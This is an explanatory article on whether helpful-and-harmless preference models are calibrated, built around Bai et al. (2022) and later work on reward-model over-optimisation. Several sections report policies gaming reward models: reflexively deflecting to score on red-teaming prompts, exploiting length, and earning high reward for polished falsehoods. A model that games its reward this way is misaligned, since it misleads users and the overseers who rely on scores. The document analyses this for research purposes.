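# Are helpful-and-harmless preference models well calibrated? The finding of Bai et al. (2022)

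## What does it mean for a preference model to be calibrated?

A preference model takes a prompt and a chatbot's response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers train the model on human choices so that, of two responses to the same prompt, the one people prefer should score higher. Later writers usually call it a reward model, because its main use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training chatbots. The difference between two scores can be converted into a probability that a person will prefer one response to the other. A preference model is calibrated when these probabilities match how often people actually prefer that response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a close match in their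 own models, at least on conversations like those in the training data.

### How RLHF produces the scores

RLHF starts with people comparing responses. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's language models and choose between two possible responses at each turn. In some conversations, workers sought help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response, so the other response counts as the better one.

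The second step is to train a preference model on these choices. It begins as an ordinary language model, with one structural change: an extra output at the end of the text that produces the score. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an earlier Anthropic paper, describes this change and the training setup that Bai and colleagues reused.

The third step uses the scores to train a second language model, the policy. The policy writes responses to prompts, the preference model scores each response, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their own data and 369,000 that a language model had generated. The preference model replaces the crowdworkers in this step because nobody could judge so many responses by hand at every stage of training.

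In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) counts the steps slightly differently, starting with the training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. Lambert also treats RLHF as only one part of how developers now finish training a chatbot. Another part is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the reward need not come from a model of human preferences.

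### From a score gap to a probability

The conversion comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength, and item A beats item B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, a line of algebra turns this into the logistic function of the score gap:

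P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Bai and colleagues also convert score gaps into Elo points, the rating unit used in chess. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, while a lead of one unit in preference-model score means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. One unit of score therefore equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

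| Score gap | Predicted preference probability | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3 on its own is neither good nor bad. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the comparisons would fit just as well if every response to one prompt gained five points and every response to another lost two. Doubling every score preserves the rankings but changes the probabilities, turning a 73% prediction into an 88% one.

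The formula also ties the model's predictions for different pairs together, because score gaps add up. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, a model that matches both rates has to predict 88% for A over C. Human choices may not fit this pattern, and when they don't, a model that gives each response a single score can't get all three probabilities right.

Training sets the scores by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the choices. For each pair it is

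loss = log(1 + e^(score of rejected response − score of chosen response))

which is the same as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the choice the person made. (The logarithms here are natural ones.) A pair with a gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13. The same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. A model that gives both responses the same score pays 0.69 either way.

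The average log loss is lowest when a model predicts the true probability. Suppose 70% of people would choose response A over response B. A model that predicts 70% has an average loss of 0.61. Predicting 90% reduces the loss when A wins, but increases it so much in the 30% of cases where B wins that the average rises to 0.76. At 99%, the average reaches 1.39. Predicting 50% is also worse than predicting 70%, with an average loss of 0.69. In general, if the true share is q, the average loss for a prediction p is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and setting the derivative to zero gives p = q.

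Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. The Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), is also proper. It can never exceed 1, while the log loss grows without limit as a wrong prediction approaches certainty. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains language models to judge pairs of responses, also notes that the logarithmic score penalizes over-confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

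Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) gives the counterexample of logistic regression, a simple statistical method that minimises a proper loss and can still be miscalibrated. Deep neural networks are often better calibrated, but only with some training methods. The argument about the 70% assumed that the model could set its probability for each pair freely and had the true share. A real preference model uses one set of parameters for all pairs and learns from a limited sample. If it is trained on the same pairs too many times, it can memorise which response won, and it will then be over-confident about new pairs. This is one reason developers usually go through the comparison data only once, as Bai and colleagues typically did. Calibration therefore has to be measured, using pairs that were not in the training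 data.

### Measuring calibration

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains calibration with weather forecasts. If a forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a preference model is calibrated at the 80% level if people chose the higher-scoring response in about 80% of the pairs where the model gave that response about an 80% chance of winning. If people chose it in only 70% of those pairs, the model is over-confident at that level, and if they chose it in 90%, the model is under-confident.

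A reliability plot shows whether a model is calibrated across the range of predicted probabilities. It plots the observed frequency in each bin of predictions against the predicted probability, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Bai and colleagues drew a variant with the score gap on the horizontal axis and the logistic curve in place of the diagonal.

The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Here is an invented test on 1,000 pairs.

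| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | People agreed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 300 | 55% | 54% | 1 |
| 60–70% | 250 | 65% | 64% | 1 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 69% | 6 |
| 80–90% | 150 | 85% | 82% | 3 |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

In the third bin, the model predicted that people would choose the higher-scoring response 75% of the time, and they chose it in 138 of 200 pairs, or 69%. The difference is 6 points, and since the bin holds a fifth of the pairs, it adds 1.2 points to the ECE. The other four bins together add another 1.2 points, so the ECE is 2.4 points, or 0.024.

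With 200 pairs, chance alone typically moves an observed share by about 3 points, so part of that 6-point difference may be noise. For the same reason, even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE above zero on a finite test. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In a toy example from Pavlovic, going from five bins to ten leaves some bins with a single case and others with none.

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. It depends only on which response scores higher, while calibration also depends on the size of the gap. Doubling all the scores of a calibrated model, as above, makes it badly over-confident without changing its accuracy.

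A preference model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. If the responses are labeled A and B at random, people will prefer A half the time, so the model's predictions are perfectly calibrated even though they don't distinguish better responses from worse ones. Pavlovic gives a similar example from image recognition, in which a classifier answers "cat" with 70% confidence for every picture and has an ECE of zero because 70% of the pictures are cats.

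If a calibrated model gives response A a probability p of being preferred, the response it rates higher will be preferred with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The model's expected accuracy is the average of that larger number over all pairs. In the invented test, this average is 70.0% but the actual accuracy is 67.6%. The shortfall equals the ECE because the model is over-confident in every bin. Modest accuracy is not necessarily a fault, because if people split 70 to 30 on every pair, no model's expected accuracy can exceed 70%.

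### Right on average, wrong in the parts

Calibration is measured across many pairs of responses. Suppose a model gives response A a 70% chance of being preferred in each pair. It is calibrated if seven in ten people would choose A in every pair, but also if everyone agrees on every pair and A is the favourite in 70% of them. A reliability plot cannot distinguish these cases when each pair has only one human choice. Pavlovic describes a stricter standard, under which the prediction must match the split of opinion on each item, but testing this requires many judgements of the same item.

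Pooling can also hide errors that run in opposite directions. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who issues two kinds of forecast. One gives 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow, and the other gives 40% sun, 30% rain and 30% snow. It rains on 20% of the days with the first forecast and 40% of the days with the second. If the two are equally common, rain follows a 30% forecast 30% of the time, even though the first forecast overstates the chance of rain and the second understates it.

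A preference model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on particular topics. Suppose that for each of 1,000 pairs of responses, half about cooking and half about medicine, a model gives an 80% probability that people will prefer a particular response. People choose that response 90% of the time on the cooking questions and 70% of the time on the medical ones. The average is 80%, so the model looks calibrated across all the pairs, but it is over-confident on medical questions.

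Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measured a very similar case with a predictor of whether a language model's answers were correct. For a set of answers on computer security, its average confidence was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% that were correct. But where the language model's written reasoning had compared several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, against 90.6% of the rest, and the predictor's average confidence was about 76% for both groups. The predictor had already undergone multicalibration, the remedy they study, for topics such as computer security. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of a chosen list of groups, so it protects only the groups on that list.

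A single overall correction can make calibration worse. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, used 1,065 synthetic questions to test a small model that picks from a list of options. The model was over-confident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and under-confident by 5 points on those with three to five. Its pooled ECE was 0.073, about half the average of 0.143 across the separate groups. Rescaling all the outputs by one common factor raised the pooled ECE to 0.173, while using a separate factor for each group lowered the group average to 0.073.

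The data for a helpful and harmless chatbot's preference model contains at least two groups of prompts, requests for help and attempts to provoke harm. A good reliability plot for the combined data does not guarantee that the model is well calibrated on each group.

### The chatbot's own confidence

Thies and colleagues point out that writers on RLHF use "calibration" in more than one sense. Many of them mean that a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right nine times in ten when it claims to be 90% sure. That sense concerns the policy and correctness, whereas a preference model's probabilities concern what people will choose, and people do not always choose what is correct. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A calibrated preference model should give such responses a high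 probability of winning.

Chatbots' stated confidence can be very far off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average stated probability was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%. It did solve a larger share of the problems it was most confident about, with 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. Results on easier material are more mixed. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and five of them had a worse Brier score than they would have earned by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

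A calibrated preference model won't necessarily produce a chatbot with calibrated confidence. The chatbot learns to write responses that score well, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier evidence that RLHF distorts a language model's probabilities.

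## What did Bai et al. measure and find?

Bai et al. plotted how often their preference models agreed with crowdworkers against the gap between the two responses' scores. For models trained only on requests for help, agreement lay very close to the logistic curve. Models trained on a mixture of help requests and red-teaming were slightly under-confident. In a separate test, accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. They later describe their models as less calibrated at high scores, but a fall in accuracy does not establish that.

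### The comparison data

The crowdworkers produced three batches of comparisons, which differ mainly in how the responses came about.

| Batch | Source of the responses | Helpfulness pairs | Red-teaming pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The first chatbot | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection-sampled | The same chatbot, showing only its best-scoring attempts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

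The first chatbot was a language model with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained it to behave as if a set of example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant always came before the user's message. For the rejection-sampled batch, this chatbot wrote several responses at a time, usually 16, and a preference model trained on the base batch picked the one to show. For the online batch, the researchers deployed new policies roughly weekly for about five weeks. The calibration results come from the static dataset, which combines the base and rejection-sampled batches. It has about 140,000 comparisons, 31% of them from red-teaming.

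Each pair has one label, the choice of the worker who held the conversation. Workers could also show how strongly they preferred a response, and were told to use the buttons near the middle when the two were equally good or bad. The researchers dropped every pair with the weakest level of preference, so the data contains no ties. They weighted the remaining pairs equally, so a mild preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. A preference model therefore can't learn from a single pair how much better the winner was. Training widens the gap between the scores of two kinds of response when one beats the other nearly every time, and keeps it narrow when the results are mixed.

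The published calibration results apply only to pairs where somebody had a definite preference, because the close calls were dropped. Suppose that workers compare 100 pairs with a score gap of 1, have no clear preference in 30 of them, and choose the higher-scoring response in 73% of the other 70, as the model predicts. The model is calibrated on those 70 pairs, but if the 30 close calls would split evenly, workers would choose the higher-scoring response in only 66% of the full 100. On a sample that kept the close calls, the same models would probably look overconfident.

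In red-teaming, each conversation continued from the response the worker had picked as more harmful. Bai and colleagues chose this rule so that workers could fully exploit a model's weaknesses, but later recommended that other developers do the opposite. Under this rule, conversations tended to get worse as they went on. The data therefore contains many examples of what a chatbot should avoid, but after the first exchange, a model can learn little from it about sophisticated ways to handle a harmful request.

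### The models and the test set

The researchers trained preference models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They trained each model first on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on crowdworkers' choices. Accuracy rose with model size and the amount of data. For helpfulness data alone, they fitted a formula that gives an accuracy of about 72% for the largest model after 80,000 comparisons. If such a model is calibrated, it gives the response it favours a chance of winning that averages about 72%, which corresponds to a score gap of just under 1.

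For most purposes, Bai and colleagues kept 5% of the static dataset for testing, or about 7,000 pairs. To study calibration, they trained on 65% and tested on the other 35%, about 49,000 pairs. A calibration plot needs the larger test set because it divides the pairs among many bins. If there were 20 equal bins, a test set of 7,000 would leave 350 pairs in each, and chance alone would typically move an observed share near 50% by 2.7 points. With 49,000 pairs, it would move the share by 1 point. Holding out more pairs meant that the models in the calibration study were trained on about a third fewer comparisons than the standard ones.

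### Accuracy at each score gap

The calibration plot has two panels, each showing accuracy at every score gap beside the logistic curve. In one, the models were trained and tested on the helpfulness data alone, and Bai et al. describe the result as "very well calibrated". In the other, the models were trained and tested on the whole static dataset and were slightly under-confident. Bai et al. published no ECE or table of the plotted values for either panel, so the finding rests on how closely the plotted accuracy follows the logistic curve. This is enough to rule out a gross mismatch, but not to compare these models precisely with later ones.

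The test was fairly demanding in one respect, because Bai and colleagues put the raw score gap straight into the logistic formula, with nothing tuned to improve the match. Many later studies adjust the scores before measuring calibration. For example, *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations with chatbots, multiplies each score gap by one constant and adds another, fitting both constants on half of the test data and measuring the ECE on the rest. This can correct scores that are uniformly too large or too small. Testing the raw scores was also more relevant to RLHF as Bai and colleagues practised it, because the raw score was the reward.

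The reason the mixture did worse is less clear. The two panels differ in both training data and test data, so the under-confidence could come from learning two tasks at once or from how the red-teaming pairs differ from the helpfulness pairs. It could also be confined to one kind of pair. Testing the mixture-trained models separately on helpfulness and red-teaming pairs would have narrowed down the explanation. The researchers suggest elsewhere that such a model may in effect classify the conversation first and then choose a score according to its type. If so, there is no particular reason for its errors to be the same size on both kinds of pair.

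The models that Bai and colleagues trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated on requests for help but badly miscalibrated on attempts to provoke harm. On red-teaming pairs, their accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing. A model always gives the response it favours at least a 50% chance of being the better one, so a model that is right less than half the time must be over-confident on average. For a chatbot that gets both kinds of message, the slightly under-confident models trained on both kinds of data are the better choice.

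Anthropic researchers wrote a set of comparisons to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The preference models got 86% of these right, but the largest model was confidently wrong on three. In each case it scored a polished, misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers was an explanation of the US presidential election that contained subtle mistakes. Bai and colleagues point out that the training data contained only text written by models, so these human-written answers were probably off-distribution.

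### Accuracy when both responses score highly

The calibration plot pools good and bad responses. A pair scoring 5 and 4 appears at the same place as a pair scoring −2 and −3, because the gap is 1 in both. To look at good responses separately, Bai et al. kept only the pairs in which both scores exceeded a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

Bai and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Telling two sophisticated responses apart may be harder and require a more capable model. The training data also contains few very good responses for the model to learn from. And when both responses are good, their scores tend to be close together.

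Accuracy also fell from batch to batch. The researchers trained a final preference model on all three batches and tested it on held-out pairs from each. It was right on 74% of the base pairs, 70% of the rejection-sampled pairs and 67% of the online pairs. The responses improved in the same order, according to the model's scores. The calibration plot doesn't include this model, which had more training data and could read conversations twice as long as the plotted models could. The researchers report only its accuracy on the three batches, not its calibration.

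A score threshold is a rough way to select good responses. Training doesn't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt, so a high threshold may select certain kinds of prompts as well as good responses. Bai et al. shifted each model's scores so that all the models had the same average, which makes their curves comparable but doesn't correct for differences between prompts.

### Why lower accuracy need not mean worse calibration

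A perfectly calibrated model should be less accurate when the gaps are small. It should be right 88% of the time at a gap of 2, but only 62% of the time at a gap of 0.5. Imagine two test sets that contain only these two gaps:

| Test set | Pairs with a gap of 2 | Pairs with a gap of 0.5 | Accuracy of a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| High-scoring responses | 20% | 80% | 67% |

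Accuracy drops by 8 points in this invented case, although every probability is exactly right. *WildReward* shows the same relationship in the opposite direction. It discarded pairs whose score gaps fell below a cut-off, and accuracy on the remaining pairs rose steadily as the cut-off increased.

Rejection sampling can narrow the gaps between scores considerably. Suppose the scores of a chatbot's possible responses to a prompt follow a bell curve, and a worker compares two responses that are each the best of 16. The average gap between their scores is then only 54% of the average gap for two random responses. A calibrated model that is right on 74% of random pairs would be right on only about 65% of these pairs. The actual drop was smaller, from 74% to 70%. An earlier preference model selected the responses, and the ones it scored highest would not always have been the ones the final model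 scored highest, which would leave wider gaps. Narrower gaps could explain the whole drop, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone whether they do.

The three reasons Bai and colleagues give have different implications for calibration. Close scores lower accuracy even when the model is calibrated. If good responses are hard to tell apart, a model that has learned this will give them similar scores and stay calibrated. The shortage of good examples is more worrying, because a model with little data on very good responses can easily get the size of the gaps between their scores wrong. It might, for instance, keep scoring longer or more detailed answers higher by the same margin, even if people care less about length and detail when comparing two very good answers.

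Calibration matters when the preference model's score is used as a reward. Suppose further training raises a policy's typical score by one point near the top of the scale. If the preference model is calibrated there, people will prefer the new response to the old one 73% of the time, the same as for a one-point gain lower on the scale. If it is over-confident there, people might prefer the new response only 60% of the time.

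### The plot that would have settled it

Later in the paper, Bai and colleagues write that preference models become "progressively less calibrated and less robust at higher scores". They cite a reinforcement-learning experiment for the robustness claim and the plot of accuracy against score gap for the calibration claim. But that plot shows only score gaps, not score levels, so it can't support a claim about higher scores. They may have had the threshold test in mind, but it measures accuracy without accounting for the gaps. They attribute the problem to a lack of data at high scores, and they proposed the online batch partly to improve calibration there. They could well be right about this, but the paper lacks a plot that accounts for both the level and the gap.

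One way to test whether the model is equally well calibrated at every score level would be to sort the test pairs by the average of their two scores, divide them into, say, three groups (low, middle and high), and draw a calibration curve for each. If it is, all three curves will follow the logistic line, and the high-scoring pairs will simply cluster at the left, where the gaps between scores are small. If the model is over-confident about good responses, the curve for the high group will fall below the line. At a gap of 2, for example, people might agree with the model 75% of the time instead of 88%.

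*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes an existing plot of this kind, the grouping diagram. It shows the accuracy of two groups within each bin, so that over-confidence in one can't cancel under-confidence in the other. Lane calls it uncommon and notes that it needs information about individual cases that some models do not output, but a preference model already outputs the score level.

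The bins would have to be narrow. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, develop a way to estimate how much the true probabilities vary among cases with the same predicted probability, and show that wide bins make this variation look larger than it is. In a bin of score gaps from 1 to 2, for example, the predictions range from 73% to 88%. If the high-scoring pairs are mostly near 1 and the others mostly near 2, the high-scoring pairs will have lower accuracy in that bin even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Comparing each group's accuracy with its own average prediction corrects for this.

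Bai et al. could have run a simpler check by using the scores and choices they already had to add a second line to the threshold plot. This line would show the average probability that the model gave to its favoured responses among the pairs above each threshold. If it matched accuracy as both fell, smaller gaps between the paired responses' scores would explain the loss of accuracy. If accuracy fell faster, the model would be over-confident about its highest-scoring pairs, and the distance between the lines would give the size of the error.

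## Does calibration survive training against the scores?

Calibration lasted for only part of training in Bai et al.'s experiments. Early on, the policies improved as their scores rose. Later, the gains were smaller when measured with a second preference model, and crowdworkers rated the final policies well below what the scores predicted. A calibration test covers responses like those in the comparison data, but training favours whatever scores highest, including responses that the preference model scores wrongly.

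### From a reward to a win rate

Bai and colleagues argue that, because the scores are calibrated, a reward that RLHF robustly achieves should imply a predictable win rate. If a policy's responses score 2 points higher than the original chatbot's, people should prefer them about 88% of the time. This holds if the responses are on-distribution, the chatbot's users have preferences like the crowdworkers', and the scores lie within the range that the calibration study covered.

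Even then, the average score gain is not enough to predict how often people will prefer the new responses. Suppose a policy gains 4 points on half of its prompts and nothing on the rest. The average gain is 2 points, but people would prefer its responses 98% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second. The overall rate would be 74%, not the 88% expected from a 2-point gain on every prompt.

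Training is meant to raise scores, so it can push them beyond the range of the comparison data. Earlier in the project, a policy's scores on requests for help stayed well inside that range, while its scores on red-teaming prompts reached the upper tail. Many policies from that period gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Deflecting was an easy way to score well on red-teaming prompts, and the data contained few examples of better responses. Training on a larger share of help requests partly fixed this.

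### Two preference models from two halves of the data

The most direct check on a reward is to have crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different points in training, which is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues also devised a cheaper check. They split the static dataset in half and trained a preference model on each half, then used one model to supply the reward and the other only to evaluate the results. Both scores should rise if the policy is improving, but the first model's score should rise faster than the other's if the policy is exploiting quirks of that model.

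The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model that supplied the reward gave higher scores than the other. The researchers repeated the test with policies and preference models of all seven sizes and concluded that larger preference models were more robust. When they trained policies against small preference models, the largest preference model eventually gave the results low scores.

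This test probably understates the problem. Both preference models learned from the same group of crowdworkers, who compared responses from the same chatbots. If workers in both halves liked broken links, both models would reward them and the scores would still agree. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same ways. They also limited responses in this experiment to 32 tokens (a couple of dozen words), compared with 128 in their other runs, which left little room for a policy to exploit a preference for long answers.

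### Predicted and actual Elo scores

Bai et al. (2022) collected crowdworkers' comparisons for the final online policies. The preference-model scores, converted to Elo points, predicted considerably higher ratings than the policies earned in those comparisons. The paper gives three reasons for the gap.

One reason for the shortfall is that the predictions and the crowdworkers' test used different conversations. For the predictions, the policy wrote a single response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' test, the two policies being compared wrote every response. When the researchers scored the responses from these live conversations, the predictions fell substantially, so the difference in conversations accounts for a good part of the shortfall.

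Score gaps add up in the formula but may not in people's choices. If a policy gains 2 points and then another 2, the formula predicts that people will prefer the last version to the first 98% of the time. If they actually prefer it 95% of the time, the true gap is only about 3, even if each step was calibrated. Bai and colleagues expect errors in this direction, and a policy that improves over a long training run goes through many such steps.

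The remaining reason is that the preference model may score the policy's responses incorrectly. The researchers checked for this by counting the higher-scoring response in each live pair as the winner and recomputing the Elo ratings from those wins. These ratings were close to those from average scores and still above the crowdworkers' ratings.

However, counting wins in this way exaggerates a policy's lead even when the preference model is perfectly calibrated. If a policy scores 1 point higher in 80 pairs and 1 point lower in 20, the count gives it an 80% win rate, or a lead of 241 Elo points. A calibrated model would predict that people choose the policy's responses 64% of the time, a lead of only 99 points. Averaging the predicted probabilities would have shown more clearly how much of the shortfall was due to the preference model's error.

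### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose a preference model gives one response a 95% chance of winning in each of 5,000 test pairs. In 99% of these pairs, people choose that response 95% of the time. In the other 1%, the response has a flaw that the model misses, and people choose it only 60% of the time. Overall, people would be expected to choose the model's preferred response 94.65% of the time. The flaw lowers the share by 0.35 points, but chance alone typically moves it by about 0.3 points, so nobody would notice the flaw on a calibration plot.

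Now suppose that training changes the policy until half of such pairs involve the flaw. The model still predicts 95%, but agreement has fallen to 77.5%. This happens if flawed responses are easier to produce, or if the policy can raise its score further by exaggerating the flaw, for example by writing longer and longer answers. The flaw's existence alone isn't enough, since both kinds of response earn the same reward at first.

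The three honesty examples that the largest preference model confidently misjudged suggest what such a flaw might look like. The worst of them, the explanation of the US presidential election, says there are 270 electors in total (there are 538) and that a candidate needs 250 to win (the real number is 270). The examples show that a polished falsehood can earn a high reward, and Bai and colleagues conclude that their models are not adversarially robust. But people wrote these examples, so a policy might not find the same weakness during training.

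*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes the underlying problem as a distribution mismatch, in which people compare responses from one policy but the optimised policy produces different ones.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. As they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the policy's gold score rose at first and then fell.

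They plotted the gold score against the distance between the new policy and the original. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours responses that the original rarely wrote. Its unit is the nat. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

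reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling, chooses one of n responses. In both formulas, α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets the damage from optimizing too far. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

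After the experiments, Gao and colleagues also calibrated these reward models by rescaling each one's scores to give the best probabilities on a validation set. Rescaling doesn't change which responses score highest, so it could not have prevented over-optimisation.

### Choosing among samples and moving beyond them

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses that the policy already produces. If 1% of its responses have some flaw, at least one of 16 samples will have it 15% of the time, so best-of-16 can select a flawed response at most that often. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update builds on the last one and the policy can end up producing responses that the original would practically never have produced. The KL divergence from the original policy is 1.8 nats for best-of-16, while Bai and colleagues report that it was typically below 100 nats in their reinforcement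 learning runs. Their reward included a penalty for this divergence, but it was only 0.001 points per nat, so it typically came to less than 0.1 points.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that correspond roughly to these two situations. Selecting the response with the top score partly selects for luck. If a score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. Calibration protects against this, because a model whose scores were right on average at every level would have scored that response only 1 point above average. The test by Bai and colleagues offers a weaker guarantee because it pools score levels.

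This kind of noise makes the true gain smaller than the apparent one, but it can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the other kind of error, which appears when the policy produces answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the comparison data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds, and calibration on the original data doesn't prevent this.

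Best-of-n can have the same problem with enough samples. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer grade-school maths problems and used a reward model to pick among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to pick from. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to unusual answers that score well for superficial reasons. They trained a second network to recognise typical answers and subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar ones from the reward score, which kept accuracy on the maths problems at 81.1% with 512 answers.

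### Errors among the best responses

A reward model's mistakes about poor responses matter much less than its mistakes about good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a version of this for an idealised policy that shifts probability towards high-scoring responses in the way the standard RLHF objective prescribes. Its win rate against the original policy is

∫ q(u) e^(tu) du / ∫ e^(tu) du

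with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Here u is a response's rank according to the reward model, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, q(u) is its true rank, and t is the strength of optimisation. The exponential gives high-ranked responses most of the weight. At t = 10, the top tenth of responses get 63% of it and the bottom half get less than 1%.

The formula gives the following win rates for three reward models. The second ranks the top tenth correctly and reverses the order of the rest. The third ranks the bottom half correctly and reverses the order of the top half.

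| KL divergence | All correct | Only top tenth correct | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 nats | 81% | 49% | 63% |
| 1.3 nats | 90% | 64% | 60% |
| 2.9 nats | 98% | 97% | 52% |

When the top half is reversed, the policy improves at first and then loses nearly all of its advantage. With a reward model that is right only about the top tenth, the policy starts poorly but ends up almost as good as it would with a perfect one. The theorem assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, so it leaves out an important kind of error, such as a preference for length.

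Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy among good responses. Their reward was a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria that one language model writes for each prompt and another checks. They compared five ways of writing rubrics, treating GPT-4.1's preferences as correct. The rubrics were right on 66–70% of response pairs from a weaker model and 40–49% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as wrong, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean the rubric did worse than guessing. As in the threshold test by Bai and colleagues, part of the drop may come from good responses being closer together.

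Basing the criteria on differences between two excellent answers raised accuracy on the stronger model's pairs from 40% to 46%, and using four pairs of excellent answers raised it to 49%. In long training runs on medical and financial questions, the policy's win rate peaked early and then dropped quickly with the cruder rubrics, but declined much later with rubrics refined on several varied pairs of excellent answers.

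### Retraining on fresh comparisons

Bai and colleagues tried to remedy the shortage of high-scoring examples by collecting the online batch. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new policy. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

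Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained on the static dataset. But the online policies were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison on helpfulness alone. One run used the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used the same number, with about 15,000 from each of the base, rejection-sampled and online batches. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

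This shows that, for the same number of comparisons, data on better responses was more useful. It doesn't separate the effect of the online data from that of rejection sampling. It also doesn't show whether calibration at high scores improved, because Bai and colleagues compared the quality of the two runs' policies and did not report the calibration of the two preference models.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the effect of retraining. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. Going from one round to two therefore raises the score as much as going from four to eight. Retraining reduces the damage from leaving the training distribution, but under the formula's assumptions it does not reduce the damage from selecting on noise.

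In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF, again with a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. It worked best to train each reward model on all the comparisons so far and to restart the policy from its original state each round. Bai and colleagues had done both. A policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

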